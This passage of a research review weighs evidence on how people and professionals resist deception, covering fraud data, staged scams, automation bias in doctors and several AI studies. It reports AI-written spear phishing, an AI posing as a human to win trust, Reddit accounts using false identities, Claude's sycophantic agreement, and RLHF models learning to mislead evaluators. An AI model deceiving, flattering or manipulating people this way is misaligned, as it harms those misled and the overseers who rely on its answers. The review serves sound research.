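If an AI system handled the replies at ten cents for each person who responds, the plausible story would cost $1,000 and earn a $99,000 profit, while the absurd one would earn $59,950. The fraudster would then do better to write to people who are harder to convince, because wasted conversations would cost little. The FBI reports that investment fraudsters already use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient.

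If such methods spread, past victims may be a poor guide to future ones. Fraudsters who paid people to write every reply had reason to avoid sceptical and well-informed targets. The small number of such people among past victims could therefore partly reflect how rarely fraudsters seriously tried to deceive them.

### Who loses money to what

There is no single type of fraud victim. The FTC compared how often older adults (60 and over) and younger adults (18 to 59) reported losing money in 2024, allowing for the size of each group:

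| Type of fraud | Older adults compared with younger adults |
|---|---|
| Technical support | 5 times as likely to report a loss |
| Prizes, sweepstakes and lotteries | 2.7 times as likely |
| Romance | 1.4 times as likely |
| Government impersonation | 1.4 times as likely |
| Investments, jobs and online shopping | Less likely |

In a technical support fraud, a warning appears on a person's screen with a phone number to call for help. Someone who knows computers well can recognise the warning as fake, so domain expertise may explain part of the fivefold difference. The way fraudsters reach people also matters, because someone who answers every call will hear more false stories than someone who lets the phone ring. Among people aged 80 and over, frauds that began with a phone call caused by far the most reported losses, whereas among older adults as a whole, frauds that began on social media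 caused the most.

Complaint data also depend on who files the report. Someone else filed about 16 per cent of the reports about people aged 80 and over, compared with around 2 or 3 per cent of those about people in their twenties to fifties. For the oldest group, the median loss in reports filed by others was $6,000, compared with $1,650 across all the group's reports. Relatives are more likely to report a large loss than a small one, so some of the apparent vulnerability of the very old may reflect who has relatives looking after their accounts.

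Younger people report some kinds of fraud more often than older people do. The FBI received 22,061 complaints of sexual extortion from people in their twenties, more than from any other age group. Their financial losses were fairly small, about $7.3 million in total, so they would be near the bottom of a ranking of victims by money lost. Those losses don't measure the distress the crime caused.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused larger losses than any other type in the FBI's data, with $7.2 billion lost across 61,559 complaints. It typically begins with a text message, an advertisement or a contact on a dating app. The fraudster moves the conversation to a private messaging service and introduces the victim to supposed experts, who recommend a trading platform. The platform is fake, but it displays growing profits, which encourage the victim to invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw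 the money, the fraudster demands taxes and fees, then vanishes.

The displayed profits defeat one of people's usual protections against a bad adviser. In experiments by Sah and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, people became more careful once they learned that an adviser had been wrong. An investor who starts with a small sum and waits for the result is checking the adviser in a similar way, but the fraudster controls the screen on which the result appears. Careful people may even invest more than careless ones, because the adviser seems to have passed their test.

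Some victims know a good deal about the subject of the fraud. The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) found that known victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on questions about finance. Victims of lottery fraud had lower incomes and less education than the investment victims. *The Psychology of Scams* (Lea, Fischer and Evans, 2009), a study for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, also found that victims often had better than average background knowledge in the area of the scam. People who took part in genuine lotteries, for example, were more likely to fall for fake ones.

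Finding more knowledgeable people among fraud victims does not show that knowledge makes people easier to deceive, because they may also receive more fraudulent pitches. People who know about investments usually have money to invest, look for opportunities and appear on lists that fraudsters buy. Suppose 1,000 investors each receive 20 fraudulent pitches a year and fall for one in 1,000, while 1,000 other people each receive two and fall for five in 1,000. About 20 investors and ten of the others will become victims, even though an investor is one-fifth as likely to fall for any given pitch.

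The knowledge may also have been of the wrong kind. Someone who understands compound interest and the risks of shares can still fail to check whether a broker has a licence, and buying lottery tickets doesn't teach people to tell a genuine prize letter from a forged one. To protect someone, domain expertise would have to cover the specific claim that was false. These studies show that people with general knowledge of a field still appear among reported victims, but they do not test experts who knew enough to expose the fraud and checked for it.

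Fraud against businesses comes closer to that test. In what the FBI calls business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. IC3 received 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with average losses of about $123,000. Many of the employees who paid presumably handle invoices for a living. But IC3 does not know how many false requests other employees refused, so only cases and experiments that follow individual professionals can show how well they resist.

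### What the figures establish

The complaints prove that people can be talked into acts far more costly than anything an experiment has asked of them. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 and over told the FBI that they had each lost more than $100,000. Even if some exaggerated or filed twice, thousands must have sent large sums to strangers because of a false story. Sceptics therefore cannot dismiss deception by objecting that laboratory studies measure only slider movements and pennies.

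Complaints and surveys also show that existing techniques are enough to defraud people. A stranger who claims to be from a bank can succeed without unusual knowledge or skill in argument if the listener does not check the claim in time. Fraud on this scale predates capable language models, and the FTC recorded rising losses in each year from 2020 to 2025. A far more capable AI system could therefore do serious damage without discovering a new weakness in human judgement.

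How much a more capable or more confident AI system could worsen fraud depends on how often fraud attempts succeed. Complaints and surveys can't show this because nobody counted the attempts. Researchers can count them if they send the messages themselves.

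## Field tests and records of real use

When researchers stage a fraud, they make the same harmless approach to everyone on a list and record how each person responds, including those who refuse and those who never realise they were deceived. This measures actual behaviour. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, by contrast, participants stated whether they intended to respond to a letter about a prize, so the researchers could not tell how many would have phoned the number.

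### A government agency that did not exist

For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented a government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. Posing as this agency in late 2021, they contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 86, about supposed suspicious activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits (the state pension and health insurance). All of them belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but nobody had told them about this experiment. The team sent letters to everyone and emails to the 223 people whose email addresses it had, and an agent tried to phone each person twice.

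Of the 644 people, 441 (68.5 per cent) neither answered the phone nor called the agency. Another 97 (15.1 per cent) spoke to the agent but were suspicious and gave no information. The remaining 106 (16.4 per cent) complied.

We don't know whether the people who did not pick up the phone would have believed the story, because they may have been wary of an unknown number or may have been out. Among the 203 who spoke to the agent, 52 per cent complied. That is a better measure of how convincing the story was, although people who answer calls from strangers may be more trusting than people who don't. The emails were much less effective, with eight of the 143 people who opened one clicking the link.

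The researchers counted people as complying if they talked to the agent without expressing doubt, even if they only confirmed that they had not changed their account. About 12 per cent of the 644 gave personal information, and nearly 5 per cent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The experiment did not test whether any of them would have sent money. Yu and colleagues expect real fraudsters, who impersonate existing agencies and put people under pressure, to do better than their agent.

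| | Did not respond | Doubted the agent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Average financial literacy score | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| Had dementia | 14% | 4% | 14% |
| Average years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Said they had been victims of fraud | 8.5% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The people who doubted the agent knew more about finance than those who complied, and the people who complied were the least aware of scams. Education, income, loneliness and general trust in others made no reliable difference. This fits the distinction between education and domain expertise, since knowing how scams work would help someone recognise this one. When the researchers left out people with dementia, those who complied were still the least aware of scams, but the differences in financial literacy could have been due to chance.

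Of the 106 people who complied, 91 did not have dementia. Those who complied were no more likely than the others to say they had been victims of fraud, so a survey about past fraud would not have identified them. The study had no younger participants, so it can't show whether older people are more vulnerable than younger ones. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, a staged test with adults of all ages, linked vulnerability to greater age and lower cognitive ability.

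### Fake phishing emails at work

Phishing messages appear to come from a trustworthy sender to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show training material to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this practice in a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a Californian health system, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months, they sent ten campaigns of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees.

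According to SC Media UK's *Research*, 56 per cent of the employees clicked at least one link, more than a quarter failed at least twice, nearly 10 per cent failed three or more times, and one person fell for all of the emails.

Some employees were more likely to click than others, but the problem was not confined to a small group, since 56 per cent clicked at least once. If every employee had received all ten emails and had the same chance of clicking each time, that chance would have to be about 8 per cent to produce this figure. Only about 18 per cent of employees would then have clicked twice or more, and 4 per cent three times or more, but the real shares were higher.

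Training reduced phishing rates by just 1.7 per cent, according to *Phishing Training Falls Short*, Witts's report on a talk by two of the researchers. Mirian told KPBS (*Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work*, 2025) that people who had just taken the annual course were as likely to click as people who had taken it up to a year earlier.

One reason may be that employees hardly looked at the material. HR Dive reports that about 75 per cent spent a minute or less on the training page and a third closed it without engaging. The trial therefore shows that training as employers usually deliver it achieves little, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to recognise phishing.

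In an earlier workplace experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the employees saw a training page if they clicked on a phishing email, and the other half did not. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other group. Training may have made some people overconfident, a risk that *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) also identifies. The 2024 study found that training worked equally well when delayed until employees were under less time pressure, and that rewards did not help. It also notes that earlier studies disagree about whether such training works.

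Medical training doesn't teach people to recognise forged emails, though many hospital staff are highly educated. The tests also count clicks, and someone who clicks out of curiosity might still refuse to enter a password.

### Phishing emails written by AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written phishing emails with human-written ones. The 101 participants, recruited mainly through universities, expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. The share of recipients who clicked was 12 per cent for a generic scam email, 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that an AI system had tailored to each recipient, and 56 per cent when people checked and edited the AI's emails.

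Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changed the result by 4 percentage points. The tailored emails clearly did better than the generic one, but the true rates for the AI and the experts could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. The experts also had a different task, since they wrote one email for their whole group. An expert who researched each recipient might have done better, but when the team tried this, it took about 34 minutes per person. The AI did it for about four cents, so AI could greatly increase the number of convincing emails people receive.

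Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. They sent each person between one and three emails, 268 in total, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked, which is 4.5 per cent of the emails sent. One of the 12 was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam. Carrier Management (2025) reports that four of the nine different emails the team used got no clicks.

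Because the two trials tested people differently, their results don't show that people at universities are five times as easy to deceive as older people. The university participants received an email about their own field, while the older volunteers received general offers, such as free coffee at a charity event. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them cautious. Their trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether using AI made the messages more effective.

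### A week of texting a stranger

Romance fraud depends on trust that a fraudster builds over weeks. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could build that kind of trust. Participants, who believed they had joined a study of how people form relationships online, texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI system pretending to be one. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

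Of the 22 people who completed the week, about ten (46 per cent) installed the AI's app and about four (18 per cent) installed the human's. Participants also rated the AI higher on trust questionnaires and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some participants may have found one app more useful than the other. The human partners were people from a university who had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work. A real fraudster, whose income depends on the outcome, might have paid the participants more attention.

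The AI may have gained its advantage by paying attention to participants. One described it as "a very good listener", and others accepted its excuses when it forgot their name or introduced itself twice. Some suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them eventually decided it was human. In the trials on political issues, AI systems seemed to persuade people mainly by supplying many facts. This AI didn't need to know more than its partner or argue better, so people who can check facts may still be open to this kind of influence.

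The trial does not show that an AI system could carry out a whole romance fraud. Participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying after the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. Finally, the trial imitated only the work of a fraud operation's junior staff. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations and learned that senior staff take over to obtain the money.

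### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a summary of the results, claims that AI replies earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The rates were 17 per cent for an AI system that saw only the post, 18 per cent for one that also had guesses about the user's age, politics and other characteristics, and 9 per cent for one trained on replies that had earned deltas, compared with 3 per cent for human replies.

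When the experiment became public, critics objected that the forum's users had not given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action. The university then told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The withdrawal was a response to how the researchers had treated people, not to a known error in the data, but it means that no journal has reviewed the figures.

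The comparison with human replies is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI persuaders, and their human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones. The AI with personal information also did better than 98 per cent of the forum's most successful users, but those users may have replied to different posts, because the researchers excluded any that required recent knowledge.

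The AI accounts also used false identities, which gave them an advantage unrelated to the quality of their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A reader persuaded by the supposed trauma counsellor may have been responding to the false credentials.

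The success rate also depends on which posts and comments are counted. The AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the rest had been deleted. If people who were not persuaded deleted their posts more often, this would have raised the AI's rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8 per cent, but some discussions included several of those comments.

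The comparison between the versions of the AI is more reliable, because the researchers did assign those at random. Adding personal information made no clear difference, which agrees with the Levers study's finding that tailoring adds little. The experiment also shows that AI-written arguments can earn deltas from people who are not paid to read them. But these people had come to the forum to hear opposing views, so they were probably easier to persuade than most.

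### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

An AI system can also influence people without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic.

A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated three risks in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risks were that the user might come to believe something false, let Claude make moral judgements for them, or hand over personal decisions to it. The risk of false belief was severe if, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

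Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted against their own values, as when someone sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The true figures may be higher, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to report it.

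Small classification errors matter a great deal when cases are this rare. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a match. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, while the reported rate corresponds to only about 1,140 in total. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

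In most conversations with a risk of false belief, Claude agreed too readily with what people already thought, and they built on its agreement. It rarely made things up outright. Claude made users surer of beliefs they had supplied themselves, unlike in the experiments where an AI system argued against a person's first answer. Handing over judgement can also be sensible, as it often is when people defer to doctors.

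Researchers cannot establish from the logs that Claude caused anyone's beliefs. For example, a man who suspects that his colleagues are spying on him might ask Claude, get its agreement, and confront them the next day. He might have confronted them anyway, or found somebody on a forum who agreed with him. To measure Claude's effect, researchers would need to compare him with similar people whose chatbot had questioned the suspicion. The logs contain no such comparison, and each conversation appears on its own, so the researchers could not follow a user from one to the next.

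For the same reason, the logs don't show whether newer models have more influence. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise may have come from a change in who leaves ratings, or from users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

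Better models could even raise the share of rated conversations that are worrying without influencing anyone more. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, 700 rated conversations remain, and the same 20 worrying ones are now 2.9 per cent of the total, up from 2.0 per cent.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favourably than average. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not to those in which they had acted in a way they regretted. User ratings may therefore fail to reveal successful deception.

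Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The study focused mainly on personal and moral decisions, and the first model removed purely technical conversations, so the difference does not show that programmers are better at resisting bad advice. If a programmer accepted a faulty design from Claude without checking it, that conversation might not have appeared in the results.

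## Studies and cases of professionals who were misled or resisted

Researchers can rarely tell from chat logs whether a professional has accepted bad advice, so they test this by showing professionals answers known to be wrong. Most of these experiments involve doctors, partly because many medical cases have an established diagnosis to compare answers with.

The word "expert" covers several abilities that a person can have separately. Domain expertise lets a kidney specialist notice that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit a blood test. Skill in argument helps a barrister find a gap in someone's reasoning, but not a false figure in it. A fraud investigator has training in spotting deception. A software engineer who works on chatbots is familiar with AI and may know that chatbots invent references. The experiments with doctors mainly test domain expertise, usually measured by years of practice,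 and a few include doctors also trained in AI. They provide almost no evidence about skill in argument or training in spotting deception, for which the best evidence comes from individual cases.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and place each in a BI-RADS category, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

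The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of the images when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so expertise helped a good deal, but even this group misjudged more than half of the images after a wrong suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have made the radiologists less wary.

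The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so some of these errors might have happened anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included such readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

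The two experiments may have differed partly because the aneurysm markings were easier to check. A specialist can look at the marked spot on an artery and recognise a harmless variation in the vessel's shape, whereas a BI-RADS category sums up a whole image and gives no single spot to inspect. But the aneurysm experiment had only three readers at each level of experience, so three other specialists might have been more easily misled.

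The table gives the share of correct readings in both experiments. The tasks differ, so results are not comparable between experiments.

| Task and experience of the readers | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays, inexperienced | not tested | 80% | 20% |
| Breast X-rays, moderately experienced | not tested | 81% | 25% |
| Breast X-rays, very experienced | not tested | 82% | 46% |
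| Scans with no aneurysm, inexperienced | 63% | not applicable | 23% |
| Scans with no aneurysm, moderately experienced | 60% | not applicable | 47% |
| Scans with no aneurysm, very experienced | 63% | not applicable | 63% |

### Physicians with a language model

Unlike a mark on a scan, a language model's advice can include a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a trial of how physicians respond to such advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted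 serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given a set containing errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This figure understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because it averages over all six cases and both groups had good advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

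After 20 hours of training, the physicians were still vulnerable to errors within their own profession. The trial cannot show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Liking or trusting AI may not make physicians much more susceptible. In an experiment from *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective for those patients. They did so regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was.

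A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, took a different approach and tried to warn physicians about particular answers. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. Because the traffic light relies on the other models for part of the checking, it will help only where they detect the error.

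None of these trials had a group without AI, so they cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) did include a group without AI. Its 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, worked on difficult kidney cases and could name up to three diagnoses. Those without AI included the right diagnosis 37 per cent of the time. Those shown suggestions from GPT-5 included it 25 per cent of the time before seeing them and 58 per cent afterwards.

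The researchers did not insert any errors, and GPT-5 alone was right 77 per cent of the time. They report that only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was also right, so the share of physicians who gave up a right answer when GPT-5 contradicted it could be considerably higher than one in 69.

The specialists were much better at ignoring GPT-5 than at learning from it. In 178 cases where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves only 85 times. Counting only the answers they kept would show their resistance to persuasion, but not that it left the other 93 diagnoses wrong. Unlike the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study, they had to commit to an answer before they saw the suggestion, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

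Bentegeac and colleagues also cite an earlier trial by Qazi's group, in which AI-trained physicians scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent without one. An earlier version of that work, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, describes 60 licensed physicians. The 42.6 per cent is lower than the 73.3 per cent that physicians scored on flawed advice, but this doesn't show that flawed advice is better than none, because the trials had different participants and their cases may have differed in difficulty.

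### Explanations that a specialist can check

In a study by Marusich and colleagues, explanations led lay people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often. Specialists may get more from an explanation, because they can check each step against what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists, averaging almost 14 years' experience, diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

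Seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with working alone. The other two formats raised it by 5 and 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time if they had seen its reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time if they had seen only the diagnosis, so detailed reasoning did not make wrong diagnoses noticeably more convincing. When the first suggestion in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists repeated it much more often, between 63 and 80 per cent of the time.

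These comparisons depend on very few cases. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list. The cases it got wrong were not all the same across the three formats. GPT-4 was also making honest mistakes, whereas a deceptive system could leave out the finding that contradicts its diagnosis.

A professional who makes the same error as an AI might have made it anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found that doctors made the AI's error in 29 of 51 cases (57 per cent) when they had seen its suggestion and in 19 of 47 cases (40 per cent) when they had not. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Attributing all 29 errors to the AI would have made its influence look more than three times as large as that difference.

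More experienced doctors may also gain less from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked 28 physicians, from recent graduates of specialist training to consultants in blood diseases, to diagnose five cases. The physicians answered first alone, then with ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and then with its reasoning as well. Less experienced physicians improved, but blood specialists showed no clear gain. When the right diagnosis was missing from ChatGPT's list, physicians often failed to improve and sometimes did worse. With seven physicians at each level, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm among the specialists.

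### Answers trained to win approval

All the advisers described so far were wrong because they made ordinary mistakes or researchers had inserted errors. Training might also make a model's errors harder to notice without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model may learn to write them.

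Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The evaluators earned more for right decisions. Correctness hardly improved after RLHF, but evaluators approved more of the answers. These are the shares of wrong answers that they accepted as right:

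| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with training on judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, with training on general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

The readers had little chance to check what they read. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), or very roughly 3,700 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 15 minutes to read one. If an editor has only three minutes, her skill with language is of limited help in spotting a quotation that the model invented to support its answer.

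The programmers had relevant expertise and could run the programs, but they were still misled. They typically wrote a few simple tests. To imitate this habit, the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. A program by the model before RLHF passed 58 per cent of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test. After RLHF, the model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing. They put in slightly more effort than before, so carelessness does not explain the result.

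Later work has cast doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that in the reading task, the model that gave the rewards was never given the text that the questions were about. It could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. In about 87 per cent of cases, the model being trained was also given too short an extract to work out the answer, so it had little opportunity to learn to be right, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

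When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, RLHF raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and left out the human evaluators. Their criticism therefore weakens the claim that normal RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports a related worry by giving theoretical conditions under which training on people's preferences makes a model agree with its users more.

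### Chess with lying advisers

Some users of the forum LessWrong tried to simulate the position of someone who relies on more capable advisers, some of whom may be lying. In their "deception chess", a player faces a strong opponent with help from advisers who are better at chess than the player, and who each argue for a move. The player knows that some advisers want him to lose, but not which ones. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a volunteer played against the computer program Komodo 12 with one honest adviser and two deceptive ones.

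Chess suits this purpose because a weak player can follow an argument for a move without being able to tell whether the move is good. Participants debated how closely the rules should match the situation they had in mind. One argued that the player should not watch the advisers play each other first, because people who rely on a far more capable AI may have no such test of its honesty. The same participant opposed letting advisers consult chess programs, because they would then recommend moves they didn't understand themselves.

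One of the deceptive advisers wrote afterwards that they had suggested a king move and that the player and both other advisers immediately disliked it. One of those two advisers was also deceptive, so a player who trusted advisers for objecting to a bad move would have gained confidence in a liar.

A few games like this prove very little, whoever wins. If the player would win half his games with entirely honest advice, he would lose two in a row a quarter of the time even if the lies had no effect. A loss to a stronger opponent is also hard to interpret, because the player might have lost anyway. A convincing test would need dozens of games with deceptive advisers, and as many with only honest ones, against opponents of the same strength. Because the advisers in these games were volunteers, such a test would still cover only human liars with a moderate advantage.

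### Investors, lawyers and an engineer

Real cases have the high stakes that experiments lack. Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in December 2008, when his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. Many customers had invested through banks and funds whose staff chose investments for a living. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were trained to find fraud and examined Madoff's business more than once, but they never confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place.

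Harry Markopolos, who worked for another investment firm, saw through Madoff's fraud. His employer had asked him to reproduce Madoff's returns, so he had a reason to work out whether they were possible. He concluded that they were not, partly because there were too few options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price) for the strategy Madoff claimed to use. He first warned the SEC in 2000. Others could have done the same calculation, but some fund managers earned fees on the money they passed to Madoff, so they had little reason to look closely. The case shows that expertise and training in spotting fraud may not help people who rely on the suspect's own records.

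In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had about 30 years of experience. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. He was unfamiliar with AI and told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. Skill in argument could not help him tell whether the cases existed, but his legal expertise should have helped, because any lawyer can look up a case. The opposing lawyers became suspicious when they could not find several of the cases. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings, although the risk is now well known.

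In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer whose job involved testing the company's language model LaMDA, concluded from his conversations with it that it was sentient. Google said that the evidence did not support him, and later dismissed him. He was far more familiar with AI than most people, but that did not give him a way to test for sentience, and no accepted test exists. He had only what LaMDA wrote, and a model trained on human writing will describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. There is no evidence that anyone was trying to deceive him. Most researchers thought he was wrong, but they could not prove it in the way that a lawyer can prove that a case does not exist.

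Cases in which professionals resisted get less attention. In 2026, an AI agent using false identities pressed a software maintainer to accept code, and he refused.

### Why well-known cases are a biased sample

People remember these cases because of how they ended, so the cases, like fraud complaints, cannot show how often people resist. If a chatbot gave 1,000 lawyers one invented citation each, and 950 checked and deleted theirs, court records would include only the 50 who filed them.

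The bias can also work in the other direction. These cases also leave out undiscovered deceptions, and experts who reject true claims rarely make the news. Madoff's fraud came to light largely because the financial crisis led customers to ask for their money back. If it had continued for another ten years, Markopolos would have looked like a crank during that time, and the investors who trusted Madoff would have looked prudent.

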